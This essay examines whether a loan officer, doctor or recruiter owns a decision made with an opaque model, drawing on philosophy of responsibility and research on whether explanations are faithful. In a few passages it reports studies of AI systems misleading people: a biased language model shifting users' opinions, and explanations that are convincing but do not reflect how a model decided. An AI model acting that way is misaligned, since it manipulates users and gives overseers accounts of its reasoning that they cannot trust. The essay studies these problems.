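# Whether post-hoc explanations can make an AI decision the decision-maker's own

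## Decisions made with a model, and explanations given afterwards

A decision-support system is a computer program that a person consults before making a decision that formally remains hers. Doctors, judges, recruiters and lenders use such systems. Many of the newer ones use machine learning, which means they apply a model, a mathematical function fitted to past cases, rather than rules written by a programmer. The model returns an output, such as a score, a class or a recommendation. A person with authority to decide (the decision-maker) reads the output and signs the decision, which then affects someone else (the decision subject).

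A decision-maker who signs off on a model's output becomes a cause of the outcome and often becomes liable for it. It is less clear that this makes the decision her own, in the sense of expressing her judgement, especially if she cannot say why the model returned what it did. According to one argument, the decision is hers only if she can faithfully reconstruct its grounds, and explanations produced after the output do not allow her to do this. The grounds here are whatever the outcome in fact depended on, whether or not anyone would accept it as a good reason. The argument draws on separate bodies of work about what makes a decision someone's own, what it is to act for a reason, and whether explanations of models are accurate.

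### The ordinary arrangement

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. Firms rarely let a model decide alone. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making. The two regulators have since run a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps, and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Only about 100 firms completed that survey, and they were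 describing themselves, but the pattern is the same as in 2024. People interviewed by the trade magazine International Finance said loan officers still handle borderline applications and give final approval for complex or large loans.

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine a patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live, and who wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but his software recommends palliative care. Bob cannot explain the software's recommendation to Alice, but he knows of studies in which following such recommendations led, on average, to better outcomes than doctors' unaided judgement, so he recommends palliative care. Muralidharan and his co-authors object that Alice cannot see how the recommendation fits her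 values. The case is just as awkward for Bob, because his reason for deferring to the software is its record, which has nothing to do with Alice in particular, and what he does know about her favours chemotherapy.

People who sign a decision without knowing its grounds can also make practical mistakes. American courts make bail and parole decisions with the help of COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the score does not account for how serious the current crime is. The judge has to combine the two herself, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers seriousness will leave it out of the decision.

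Liability for decisions of this kind is unsettled. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38% of regulators, but only 18% of the industry, would place primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial institution. Deciding who is liable would still leave open whether the loan officer's refusal expressed anything she thought.

### Why the builders cannot simply look

Sometimes the people who built a model could tell the decision-maker how it works but will not. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to understand from models that a company keeps secret, and much of the opacity in banks comes from secrecy. In the 2026 UK survey, as reported by 凤凰网, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances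 of safety.

Complexity is the harder obstacle, because it would remain even if every supplier published everything. It comes from how the models are made. To train a model for lending, a developer assembles past loans whose results are known and chooses a general form of function with many adjustable parameters. A training procedure then changes the parameters step by step so that the function's outputs match the known results more closely. Nobody chooses the final values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the builders specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

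Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, use Anders Søgaard's terms to divide the resulting opacity into two kinds. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters, which are sensitive to small changes in the data and even to the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell by inspecting the model why it returns a given output for a given input. A diagnostic model may have millions of parameters, far more than a person can hold in mind. Inference opacity matters more to a decision-maker because she is about to endorse one of the model's outputs and can do so without knowing how it was trained.

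Knowing what the developers trained the model to do does not fill the gap. Bob's software is meant to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that weights each year of life by the patient's health during it. Muralidharan and colleagues observe that tests can show that its recommendations usually maximise this quantity without showing that the software calculates it at all. The software connects diagnoses and histories to treatments through some function that tends to agree with the stated aim, but nobody knows what that function is. Bob would want to know whether it gave weight to an expectation that Alice would suffer badly under chemotherapy, or to an expectation that she would die before the birth in any case.

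Large language models, which are increasingly used as general-purpose assistants at work, are more opaque still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models with billions or trillions of parameters in which information is spread across many units, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Research on this is advancing, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers of the most advanced models now study the models' internals to supplement their safety evaluations. These methods are still far from being something a loan officer could use.

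### Readable as built, or explained afterwards

A developer can respond to opacity either by building a model that people can read or by keeping the opaque model and attaching an explanation to it.

Readable models are a serious option in lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition to predict repayment, and explain the predictions, using data on roughly 10,000 applications for home equity credit, each described by 23 features. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, report that IBM's entry consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, entered a points system instead. For example, an applicant whose external risk estimate is 33 collects 0.782, 0.748, 0.595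 and 0.768 points for falling below four successive thresholds, less a fixed 1.094, which adds 1.799 points to the predicted risk. An officer could check that sum by hand, and in such a model the calculation is itself the explanation.

Researchers dispute how much accuracy a lender gives up by insisting on a readable model. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, and *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* likewise describes accurate and readable models that appear to avoid it. The FICO result suggests that any loss of accuracy is small. Rudin concedes that for images it is much harder even to define a readable model, and Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models have sometimes struggled to match opaque ones on complex tasks. Many decision-makers will therefore keep using opaque models and explaining their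 outputs afterwards.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that comes from a separate step, after the model has finished training or has already answered. There are several families:

- A feature attribution is a list of numbers saying how much each input contributed to one output.
- A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to imitate the complex one, over all inputs or near one case.
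- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output.
- An explanation by example presents the known cases most similar to the one at hand.
- A language model's written account is text, generated by the model itself, that gives reasons for its answer.
- Mechanistic interpretability looks inside the network for the components that produced the output and for the connections between them.

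The Bank of England found that 81% of UK firms using AI in 2024 used some method of explanation, most often a ranking of features by importance or a kind of feature attribution based on Shapley values, a formula for dividing credit among contributors. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies in their operations. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that techniques designed for a single prediction give only fragments of an explanation when several AI agents plan and act over many steps. Post-hoc explanation is easier when one person approves a single output, and difficulties that appear in that case are unlikely to disappear in harder ones.

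An explanation can also be local, concerning one output, or global, concerning the model as a whole. Arya and colleagues describe a financial institution that wanted to know which features generally matter most to a model's decisions (a global question) and which features drove the decision for a certain input (a local one). The officer with one application in front of her seems to need a local explanation, but it may not be enough, as the loan example below shows.

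An explanation of either scope can be plausible without being faithful to how the outcome was reached. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, a second model could match many of its predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black, but this rule would misstate how the first model made them. Chen and colleagues describe a milder problem in the notices that accompany consumer credit scores. The same person may read that low credit usage is good ("the lower the better") and that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. These statements leave the reader unsure whether to borrow more or less, and explain little about how the score was calculated.

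Much of the debate over post-hoc explanations is about whether they are useful. Hatherley and his co-authors accept that these explanations only approximate what the model does, but defend them because they can still help. They cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had maps of the image regions that most influenced the output. This is a good reason to supply the maps, but it does not settle whose decision the diagnosis was, because a person can be right more often by knowing better when to defer to the model.

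### The loan example

A small artificial case makes it possible to compare an explanation with the truth, which is rarely possible with a real model. A lender's model takes three yes/no facts about an applicant: whether she has a short job history (A), whether she has high debt (B), and whether she lives in a postcode on a certain list (C). The model's rule, F, is to refuse the loan if C holds, or if A and B both hold:

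F = C or (A and B)

| Short job history (A) | High debt (B) | Listed postcode (C) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | approve |

Like IBM's competition entry, F is a short list of conditions, any one of which is enough. Anyone who saw F could understand it, but in the example nobody at the lender sees it. F stands in for whatever a real model's parameters compute.

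The applicant has all three features, as in the first row of the table, so the model outputs "refuse". The loan officer has only the application and this output, and she must sign.

What would the loan officer need to know for the refusal to be her decision? If she sees only the model's output, she is in Bob's position, or a worse one if she has no evidence of the model's record. She might be told that the applicant has a short job history and high debt, and that the model refuses people with both. This is true, and many loan officers would think it a respectable reason to refuse. But if the applicant cleared her debts and applied again, the model would still refuse her because of her postcode, and the officer would not know why. An explanation that mentioned only the postcode would also be true, but it would omit the job history and debt, which together are sufficient for refusal. Only the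 whole of F includes everything the output depended on, and F is a global explanation, covering applicants the officer will never meet. She may need only the part that bears on this applicant.

Suppose also that the officer would never accept a postcode as a reason to refuse anyone. If she had known F, she would have endorsed one of its two routes to refusal and rejected the other, and this applicant meets the conditions of both. She might reply that the postcode made no difference, because the model would have refused without it. But the same is true of the debt and the job history. Changing any single fact in the first row still gives "refuse", so by that test none of them made a difference. If her only explanation mentioned job history and debt, she would be signing off on the refusal for a reason she accepts, when a reason she would have rejected was also enough to produce it.

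She may have a complaint, or she may have all she needs, since there is a good case for refusing this applicant and she can see it. The answer depends on whether owning a decision requires a faithful account of its grounds and, if it does, whether the available methods of explanation give the decision-maker one.

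## What makes a decision someone's own

A loan officer who signs a refusal owns that decision if it expresses her own judgement of the applicant. Ownership is distinct from her other relations to the refusal. She causes it, because no refusal goes out without her signature, and the lender has given her the authority to make it. She is accountable for it if others may fairly blame or penalise her should it prove wrong, and answerable for it if she can explain and justify it to them.

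The five usually go together when a person decides unaided, but one can't be reliably inferred from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it but may not be to blame. Final authority doesn't establish the others either. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes Herbert, an executive with final authority over hiring, who interviews the candidates, ranks them and signs off on the choice. If a model did the interviewing and ranking and Herbert only signed, his authority would be the same. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human*, makes a similar point about art. Someone can enter many prompts and pick the final image while working mainly within possibilities that the system supplied, so making the final choice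 does not make that person the author.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in a 1996 article. For Watson, an action is attributable to a person when it comes from her values and so reveals something about her. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes such an action as expressing who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Accountability concerns what others may demand of her and how they may treat her if she falls short, which raises questions of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson thought the two could diverge in someone whose squalid circumstances had made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for other people's standards. His actions may still express his values, but his history counts against blaming him fully.

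A person can also be accountable for a decision that is not attributable to them. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, mentions the manager who takes the blame for an employee's decision. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, goes further and argues that anger and resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the person's judgements or cares. If that is right, the loan officer could deserve blame for a refusal that was not her own in any deeper sense.

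David Shoemaker added answerability as a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). In one example, the mother of a serial killer still cares for her son, though she judges him worthless. Her caring reflects who she is, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, because it does not rest on reasons. To separate answerability from accountability, he imagines George, who gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary despite her hints. This disappoints Martha and reflects badly on what George thinks important. In a second version, George has had several affairs, which break a basic demand of the marriage and make him liable to her anger.

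Smith's (2012) reply to Shoemaker, which shares the main title *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, the mother does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son; a woman who had given him up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel the same. Smith also thinks George is answerable in the same way for the flowers and the affairs, and the affairs are just worse.

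Part of the difficulty is that "answerable" has two meanings. For Smith, a person is answerable for whatever reflects her evaluative judgements, because it then makes sense to ask her for a justification, even if she has forgotten her reasons. For Zeiser, she is answerable if she can give that justification. The loan officer can be answerable in Smith's sense but not in Zeiser's. It makes sense to ask why she relied on the model, since relying on it reflected her judgement, but she cannot say why this applicant was a bad risk. Zeiser thinks she may still deserve blame for negligently relying on a system she did not understand.

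Authors also use these labels differently. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker's later book, he ties attributability to a person's character, answerability to her judgement and accountability to her regard for others. Zeiser counts the expression of a person's value judgements as attributability. Ownership therefore falls under answerability for Shoemaker and under attributability for Zeiser.

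### Zeiser's recruiter

Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter with many applicants for one job. Working alone, she would look for a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics. She would aim for gender balance and diversity but sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills first. These assessments make the choice hers. Because time is short, she uses a tool that ranks the applications and recommends candidates. She understands it fairly well but does not know exactly how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how it accounts for diversity.

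As Zeiser defines it, an attributability gap arises when a person makes a decision using a tool whose built-in values significantly influence the outcome, and she has not endorsed those values as her own. The gap does not depend on error, because a tool could have every fact about the candidates right and still weigh those facts differently than Susan would.

Susan might happen to value exactly what the tool favours. Zeiser holds that this would not be enough to make the decision her own, because she would need insight into what the tool favours. He cites a related observation by the philosopher Zheng about implicit bias, that a person who would endorse the influence of her bias if she knew of it differs morally from one who would not. But Susan would endorse what the tool favours if someone showed it to her, so the accidental match passes Zheng's test. Zeiser's stricter condition needs a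 different defence. One is that if Susan agrees with the tool by luck, her values had no part in the outcome, since she would have signed the same recommendation had she valued something else. If she has seen what the tool favours, and would have set its recommendation aside had she disagreed, her values helped determine whom the company hired.

One way to close the gap is for the decision-maker to endorse the tool's values, which requires her to know what they are. Zeiser thinks she could use a global explanation when she first adopts the tool, and local ones after that. He does not expect much from current methods. A heat map, for example, highlights the regions of an image that mattered, but the user still has to work out whether it was reasonable for them to matter. Where possible, he prefers models that people can understand from the outset.

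Knowing the tool's values is little help to someone who rejects them, so Zeiser also considers letting users adjust them. He favours tools that apply preferences the user has stated, or has picked from a menu, over tools that infer her preferences from data about her. The loan officer could use such a setting to remove the postcode from F, if she knew it was there. Some tools have nothing so definite to adjust. One system for breast cancer predicts which treatment other physicians would choose. Its users can read the prediction as a recommendation, but they cannot easily tell what idea of a good treatment it is based on.

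Another strategy is to limit the tool to description. Software may classify a mole as potentially cancerous and leave a doctor to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. Zeiser thinks this helps, but he thinks descriptive tools involve value judgements too. Developers have to choose what the model should detect, how to sample the data and whether the outputs should meet some standard of fairness. He cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs did worst on darker-skinned women. Carelessness may explain the flaws in the original data, but anyone correcting them also has to make value judgements about fairness and history. How sure a person wants to be before she acts is also part of her character, so a careful clinician can express that care only if she understands how the tool affects it.

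People already rely on scientific studies and testimony that contain other people's value judgements. Zeiser accepts this and suggests that ownership comes in degrees, depending on how much evaluation a person has unknowingly handed over and how well her values agree with those built into the tool. Even accidental agreement therefore adds some ownership. How much a shortfall in ownership matters depends on how important individual judgement is to the task.

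### Motives, mechanisms and authenticity

An older tradition, in which Harry Frankfurt is a central figure, holds that an action is a person's own when she endorses the desires behind it, meaning that they accord with her values or with her desires about what should move her. A hypnotised person fails this condition. Frankfurt also argued that it need not matter whether someone could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Jones is considering an action, and Black stands ready to make him perform it if he shows signs of holding back. Jones goes ahead unprompted, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he acted for reasons of his own. The loan officer can override the model, so she has the alternative that Jones lacked, but it does not follow that she refuses a loan for reasons of her own.

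If a decision is someone's own when they endorse their motives for it, the officer may meet the standard too easily. Suppose she signs a refusal because the model has a good record, and she fully endorses that motive. Her signature is then her own, even if the refusal depended only on a postcode, which she would never accept as a reason. It seems more accurate to say that she owns her reliance on the model but not the judgement about the applicant. Zeiser's version of endorsement avoids this problem because it applies to the values in the tool as well as the user's motives.

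Both kinds of endorsement face an objection that Susan Wolf raised against Frankfurt's tradition. A person's values may themselves come from something, such as a traumatic childhood, that makes us doubt whether she is responsible for them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) raises a similar worry about AI. It divides a decision-maker's autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgements in her field, and authenticity, which requires her values to be genuinely her own. It cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a language model biased to one side. Participants tended to adopt the model's view, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% noticed it when it contradicted that opinion. The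 experiment did not follow people over months of use, but a loan officer who worked with F for long enough might come to regard postcodes as a good reason. She would then endorse the model's values because she had picked them up from the model. The paper proposes that, at a minimum, a person must be able to become aware of such a shift.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza apply the idea of ownership to the process that leads to an action, which they call a mechanism. A person has the control that responsibility requires when her action comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Such a mechanism may miss some good reasons, but those it registers form an understandable pattern that includes moral ones. Kozlovski notes that drugs, manipulation or brainwashing can prevent a mechanism from being a person's own. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven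 adapted these conditions to automated systems, calling the result meaningful human control. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person must understand what the system can do and recognise her own responsibility for its behaviour.

In the loan example, it is hard to say which mechanism to examine. The officer's own reading of the application responds to many reasons, but it may have played no part in the refusal. If the mechanism is the model together with her habit of signing, it responds only to three facts about the applicant. Responsiveness to reasons explains what is wrong with signing automatically better than endorsement of motives does. It is less useful for detecting a difference in values between a process and its user, because the process can respond to many reasons and still weigh them in a way the user would reject.

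In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan calls a decision authentic if it accords with the ideals that the person making it sincerely accepts at the time. An uncoerced decision can still be inauthentic, because people can freely act against their own values. Hallie, a hiring manager committed to fairness, uses a filter to reduce more than 250 applications to 15, interviews six people and hires one who does well. If the filter excluded equally good candidates because of some irrelevant feature of their résumés, her decision was still inauthentic. In another version, Hallie does not care about fairness and is happy for an assistant to discard anyone who is not the "right kind of people". Karlan accepts that this decision may be authentic but finds nothing else to recommend it, so a decision can be someone's own without being good.

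Karlan describes a doctor, Dahlia, who is treating an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. Software predicts that the patient would want aggressive treatment, so Dahlia provides it, but the patient wakes up and says she would have refused. Karlan thinks it reasonable for Dahlia to feel regret, and concludes that facts she could not have known can bear on whether her decision was authentic. Even if going against the patient's wishes made the decision inauthentic, it still seems to have been Dahlia's own, because it expressed her respect for those wishes.

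### Walton's objection

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, also discusses a recruiter but describes her problem differently. Her firm has bought a tool trained on past hiring to predict "high performers". She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who decided, so Walton counts the decision as attributable to her. But it lacks an act of evaluation, because nobody considered whether "high performer", as the tool defines it, was the right thing to look for in this role. If the hire goes badly, Walton expects the recruiter to be blamed anyway, because she handled the decision last and is easy to replace.

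This disagreement with Zeiser is partly about the word "attributable". Walton calls a decision attributable to someone if she is connected to it closely enough for others to hold her to account, whereas Zeiser means that it reflects her values. Both could agree that the firm can name the recruiter and that the ranking does not express her judgement.

Walton's more substantial objection is that Zeiser requires only that people be able to endorse the tool's values, when someone must actually exercise judgement. A recruiter who would defend the tool's idea of merit if challenged has still not chosen it. The objection is only partly fair, because Zeiser's definition depends on whether the recruiter *has* endorsed the values. But it does count against his remedy, which he describes as giving people the chance to endorse them, because many users would never take that chance.

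Walton proposes authorship instead of endorsement. Authorship requires someone to exercise judgement at five points: the ends the system serves, the standards its outputs must meet, the checking of those outputs, their acceptance, and the final form that someone stands behind. People can settle the ends and standards once, perhaps far from the person who signs, but the other three need fresh judgement in every case. A doctor who uses software to draft a clinical note satisfies all five when she works to her profession's standards, checks the draft against what happened in the appointment, corrects it and signs it. An operator who accepts a system's ranking of customer support tickets by how likely they are to escalate may author nothing. The ranking is correct and nobody disputes the definition of escalation, but she never decided what standard a prediction must meet before she acts on it.

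Walton says that the doctor adopted her profession's standards, though she did not invent them, whereas the recruiter's firm merely bought a product that contained a standard. Ye (2026) similarly argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a peer reviewer can own a criticism generated by a model if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. If a person can adopt a standard that came from elsewhere, Walton's position is much closer to Zeiser's than he suggests, because recognising and accepting a value choice is very like endorsing a value with insight into it. Walton's more distinctive claim is that someone must check and accept each output, in addition to giving a general endorsement.

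### Four decisions about one loan

Suppose that an applicant has a short job history and high debt but does not live in a listed postcode. F still returns "refuse", and it does so only because of facts that the officer considers relevant. She might respond in four ways:

- She signs whatever the model returns, without opening the application (a rubber stamp).
- She believes that a short job history and high debt together justify a refusal. She does not know that the model applies the same rule, and signs because of its record without weighing the application herself (an accidental match).
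- She knows the rule and supports it in general. This applicant, however, is a newly qualified doctor with student debts, and the officer thinks that refusing her is a mistake. She signs anyway (a general endorsement).
- She thinks the same about the doctor and approves the loan (an override).

None of the authors discusses all four cases, but their accounts imply these answers to the question of whether the decision is the officer's own:

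| Account | Rubber stamp | Accidental match | General endorsement | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiser | No | Not fully | In part | Yes |
| Frankfurt's endorsement of motives | Only her reliance on the model | Only her reliance on the model | If she endorses her motive for complying | Yes |
| Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Karlan | If the result fits her values | Probably | Not if it goes against her values | Yes |
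| Walton | No | No | If she judges that the rule should still apply | Yes |

The accidental match matters most to the argument from reconstruction. If it is enough for a decision to fit the officer's values, she does not need an explanation; the lender only has to find a model whose decisions fit her values. Karlan's working definition suggests that fit is enough, though Karlan leaves open how much a person must know for her decision to be authentic. If her values must also have helped to produce the decision, as Zeiser's position seems to require, she needs a way to find out what the output depended on before she accepts it. The rubber stamp is a clearer failure because the officer has not applied her values, whatever they are, to the applicant's case.

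The officer who endorses the rule in general already knows why the model returned "refuse", so no explanation could make the refusal hers. That depends on why she signs. If she thinks treating all applicants by the same rule matters more than being right about this one, the refusal expresses her judgement about consistency. If she signs to avoid an argument with her manager, it does not express her view of the applicant or of the rule. Fischer and Ravizza's account does not distinguish between these cases, since in both the officer recognised a reason to approve the loan and could have acted on it.

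On all the accounts, the officer's override is her own decision. She can defend the approval from the application alone, without knowing why the model disagreed. A person can therefore own a decision made with an opaque model, as long as the decision is not based on the model's output. But the officer may have let forty-nine other refusals stand in the same week. She could have overridden any of them, including any she never read, so the power to override cannot be what makes a refusal hers.

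## The argument from reconstruction, premise by premise

If the power to override a refusal does not make it the officer's own, something else must. One proposal is that she has to know what the refusal depended on and accept it as a reason. Applied to people who sign a model's outputs, the proposal becomes an argument:

1. A decision is a person's own only if it rests on grounds that she accepts as reasons.
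2. If she adopts an output because the model gave it, the outcome rests on the model's grounds.
3. She can accept those grounds only if she knows them, and for this she needs a faithful reconstruction of them.
4. Post-hoc explanations do not supply a faithful reconstruction.
5. So a decision that she adopts in this way is not her own.

The premises come from writers with different aims, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Zeiser comes closest to premises 1 and 3, because he requires a decision-maker to endorse a tool's values with actual insight into them. Cao defends a parallel to premise 1 for creative work, arguing that authorship depends on whether a person's judgement and reasons shape the result. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, support premise 3 but are hopeful about explanations. Rudin is the main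 source for premise 4, though she is concerned with errors in high-stakes decisions and does not discuss ownership.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Suppose the officer refuses a loan because the model returned "refuse". By premise 2, the decision rests on the model's grounds, so by premise 1 it is hers only if she accepts them. By premise 3, she cannot accept them without a faithful reconstruction, and by premise 4, the explanation on her screen is not one. The decision is therefore not hers, provided she has no other way to learn the grounds. An officer using IBM's two-rule model could read the grounds directly from the model, so the argument does not apply to her.

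What a decision "rests on" is also ambiguous. The officer's signature rests on the model's record, which she accepts as a reason, but the refusal of this applicant rests on whatever the model responded to. The argument works only if "decision" means the judgement that this applicant should not have the loan. Someone could reply that an officer with fifty files a day needs to own only her policy of relying on the model. That may be true of many routine decisions, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that the judgement about the applicant is not hers.

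Premises 1 and 3 are conceptual. They concern what it is to own a decision and to accept a ground, and no experiment on a model could refute them. Premise 4 is empirical, and a better method of explanation could make it false. Premise 2 is partly conceptual and partly empirical. If the officer would have signed whatever the model returned, it is nearly a truism that the model's grounds settled the outcome, but whether she would have done so is an empirical fact about her. The premise does not cover an officer who refuses for independent reasons.

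Premise 3 needs more defence than it may seem to, because people often accept things wholesale. The officer might say that she accepts whatever the model relied on. Baum and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is enough. In their example, Herbert, a human-resources manager, has picked April as one of the three best applicants, on good but inconclusive grounds. The hiring system leaves her out of its top three. It may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased against Black women. Herbert cannot tell which, so he cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own, and his choice will be arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues concede that the system's track record can sometimes settle the matter. It cannot when Herbert's record is equally good, or when nobody can measure success, which is a common problem in hiring.

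Their main conclusion, about blame, is that a person is responsible for an action only under descriptions she is in a position to know, so Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her. They add in a footnote that someone who cannot access the system's reasons cannot act for those reasons, which is the point premise 3 requires. If the officer says she accepts whatever the model relied on, she expresses trust in the model but has not yet formed a view about postcodes.

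### Davidson's "because"

The officer could often defend a refusal without knowing its grounds, by finding something discreditable in the application and citing that. The argument from reconstruction treats this as inadequate, for a reason Donald Davidson gave in his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Someone may have a good reason to do a thing and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). The reason explains his action only if he did it *because* he had that reason.

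Philosophers distinguish a justifying reason, which counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acted on it, from a motivating reason, for which someone actually acted. The applicant in the third row of the loan table has a short job history and a listed postcode but no high debt, and the model refuses her. An officer who thinks a short job history is a reason for caution has a justifying reason for the refusal. But the model refused her because of her postcode, and would have done so even if she had spent thirty years in the same job. An officer who cites her job history is therefore defending the refusal with a reason that played no part in it.

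Davidson took the "because" to be causal. On his account, a person acts for a reason when a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, together with a belief that this action is of that kind, causes him to act. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries had thought that reasons could not be causes, and his article did most to overturn that view. The argument from reconstruction does not depend on whether he was right, because it requires only that agents can act on one reason rather than another. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* points out that Davidson's case relies on this contrast, and that his opponents can also explain it by holding that some reasons move a person more strongly.

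Davidson also saw that causation is not sufficient. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause him to let the man fall, but he does not do so intentionally. Similarly, an officer might read a correct account of a model's grounds and sign because it looked thorough, without weighing anything in it. A faithful reconstruction is therefore at most necessary for ownership, which is all the argument is meant to show.

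### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) likewise distinguishes whether an explanation makes sense to a user from whether it accurately reflects the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, because she will take it for the model's reasoning.

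People cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation closely. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people decide better with explanations than without them does not reveal unfaithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. In contrast, Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

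An explanation can match a model's outputs in most cases without being faithful to the model. Researchers often call this agreement fidelity, meaning the share of cases in which a simple imitation returns the same answer as the model. Suppose someone tells the loan officer that the model refuses anyone with at least two of the three features. This rule matches F in seven of the eight rows of the table, including the applicant's own. The exception is a person whose only feature is a listed postcode, whom F refuses and the rule does not. An officer who relied on the rule would wrongly believe that a postcode alone never leads to refusal, and that this applicant would get the loan if she cleared her debts and stayed in her job. Rudin's race-based imitation of a rearrest model is misleading in the same way.

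Researchers do not agree on how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to the explanations, which are often ambiguous. An explanation that picks out two features could mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. For the applicant with all three features, the job history and debt were enough for a refusal, but the refusal did not depend on them, because her postcode would have produced it anyway. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation's purpose has to determine which claim it should get right. If the purpose is to let someone own a decision, we can tell from the premises what the explanation must achieve.

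### Four tests

The outcome has to rest on the grounds the officer accepts. She must therefore know the actual grounds (accuracy), and the outcome must not also depend on others she would reject (completeness). Accepting a ground as a reason involves judging it, so she must be able to judge it (assessability). Her acceptance can contribute to the decision only if it comes before the decision is made (timing).

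An explanation is accurate if changing the factor it cites changes the outcome in the way described. Lumbroso proposes a similar check for the records that AI coding agents leave of their work. For every consequential choice, the record should include the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently, and a second reader should be able to predict from the record what the agent will do when something changes. This check can expose a made-up condition, but it can't be applied to an explanation that gives no condition. The loan officer could run the test herself if the lender let her edit the application and resubmit it. If she were told that high debt caused the refusal, she could remove the debt from the application. If the result was still "refuse", she would know that something was wrong.

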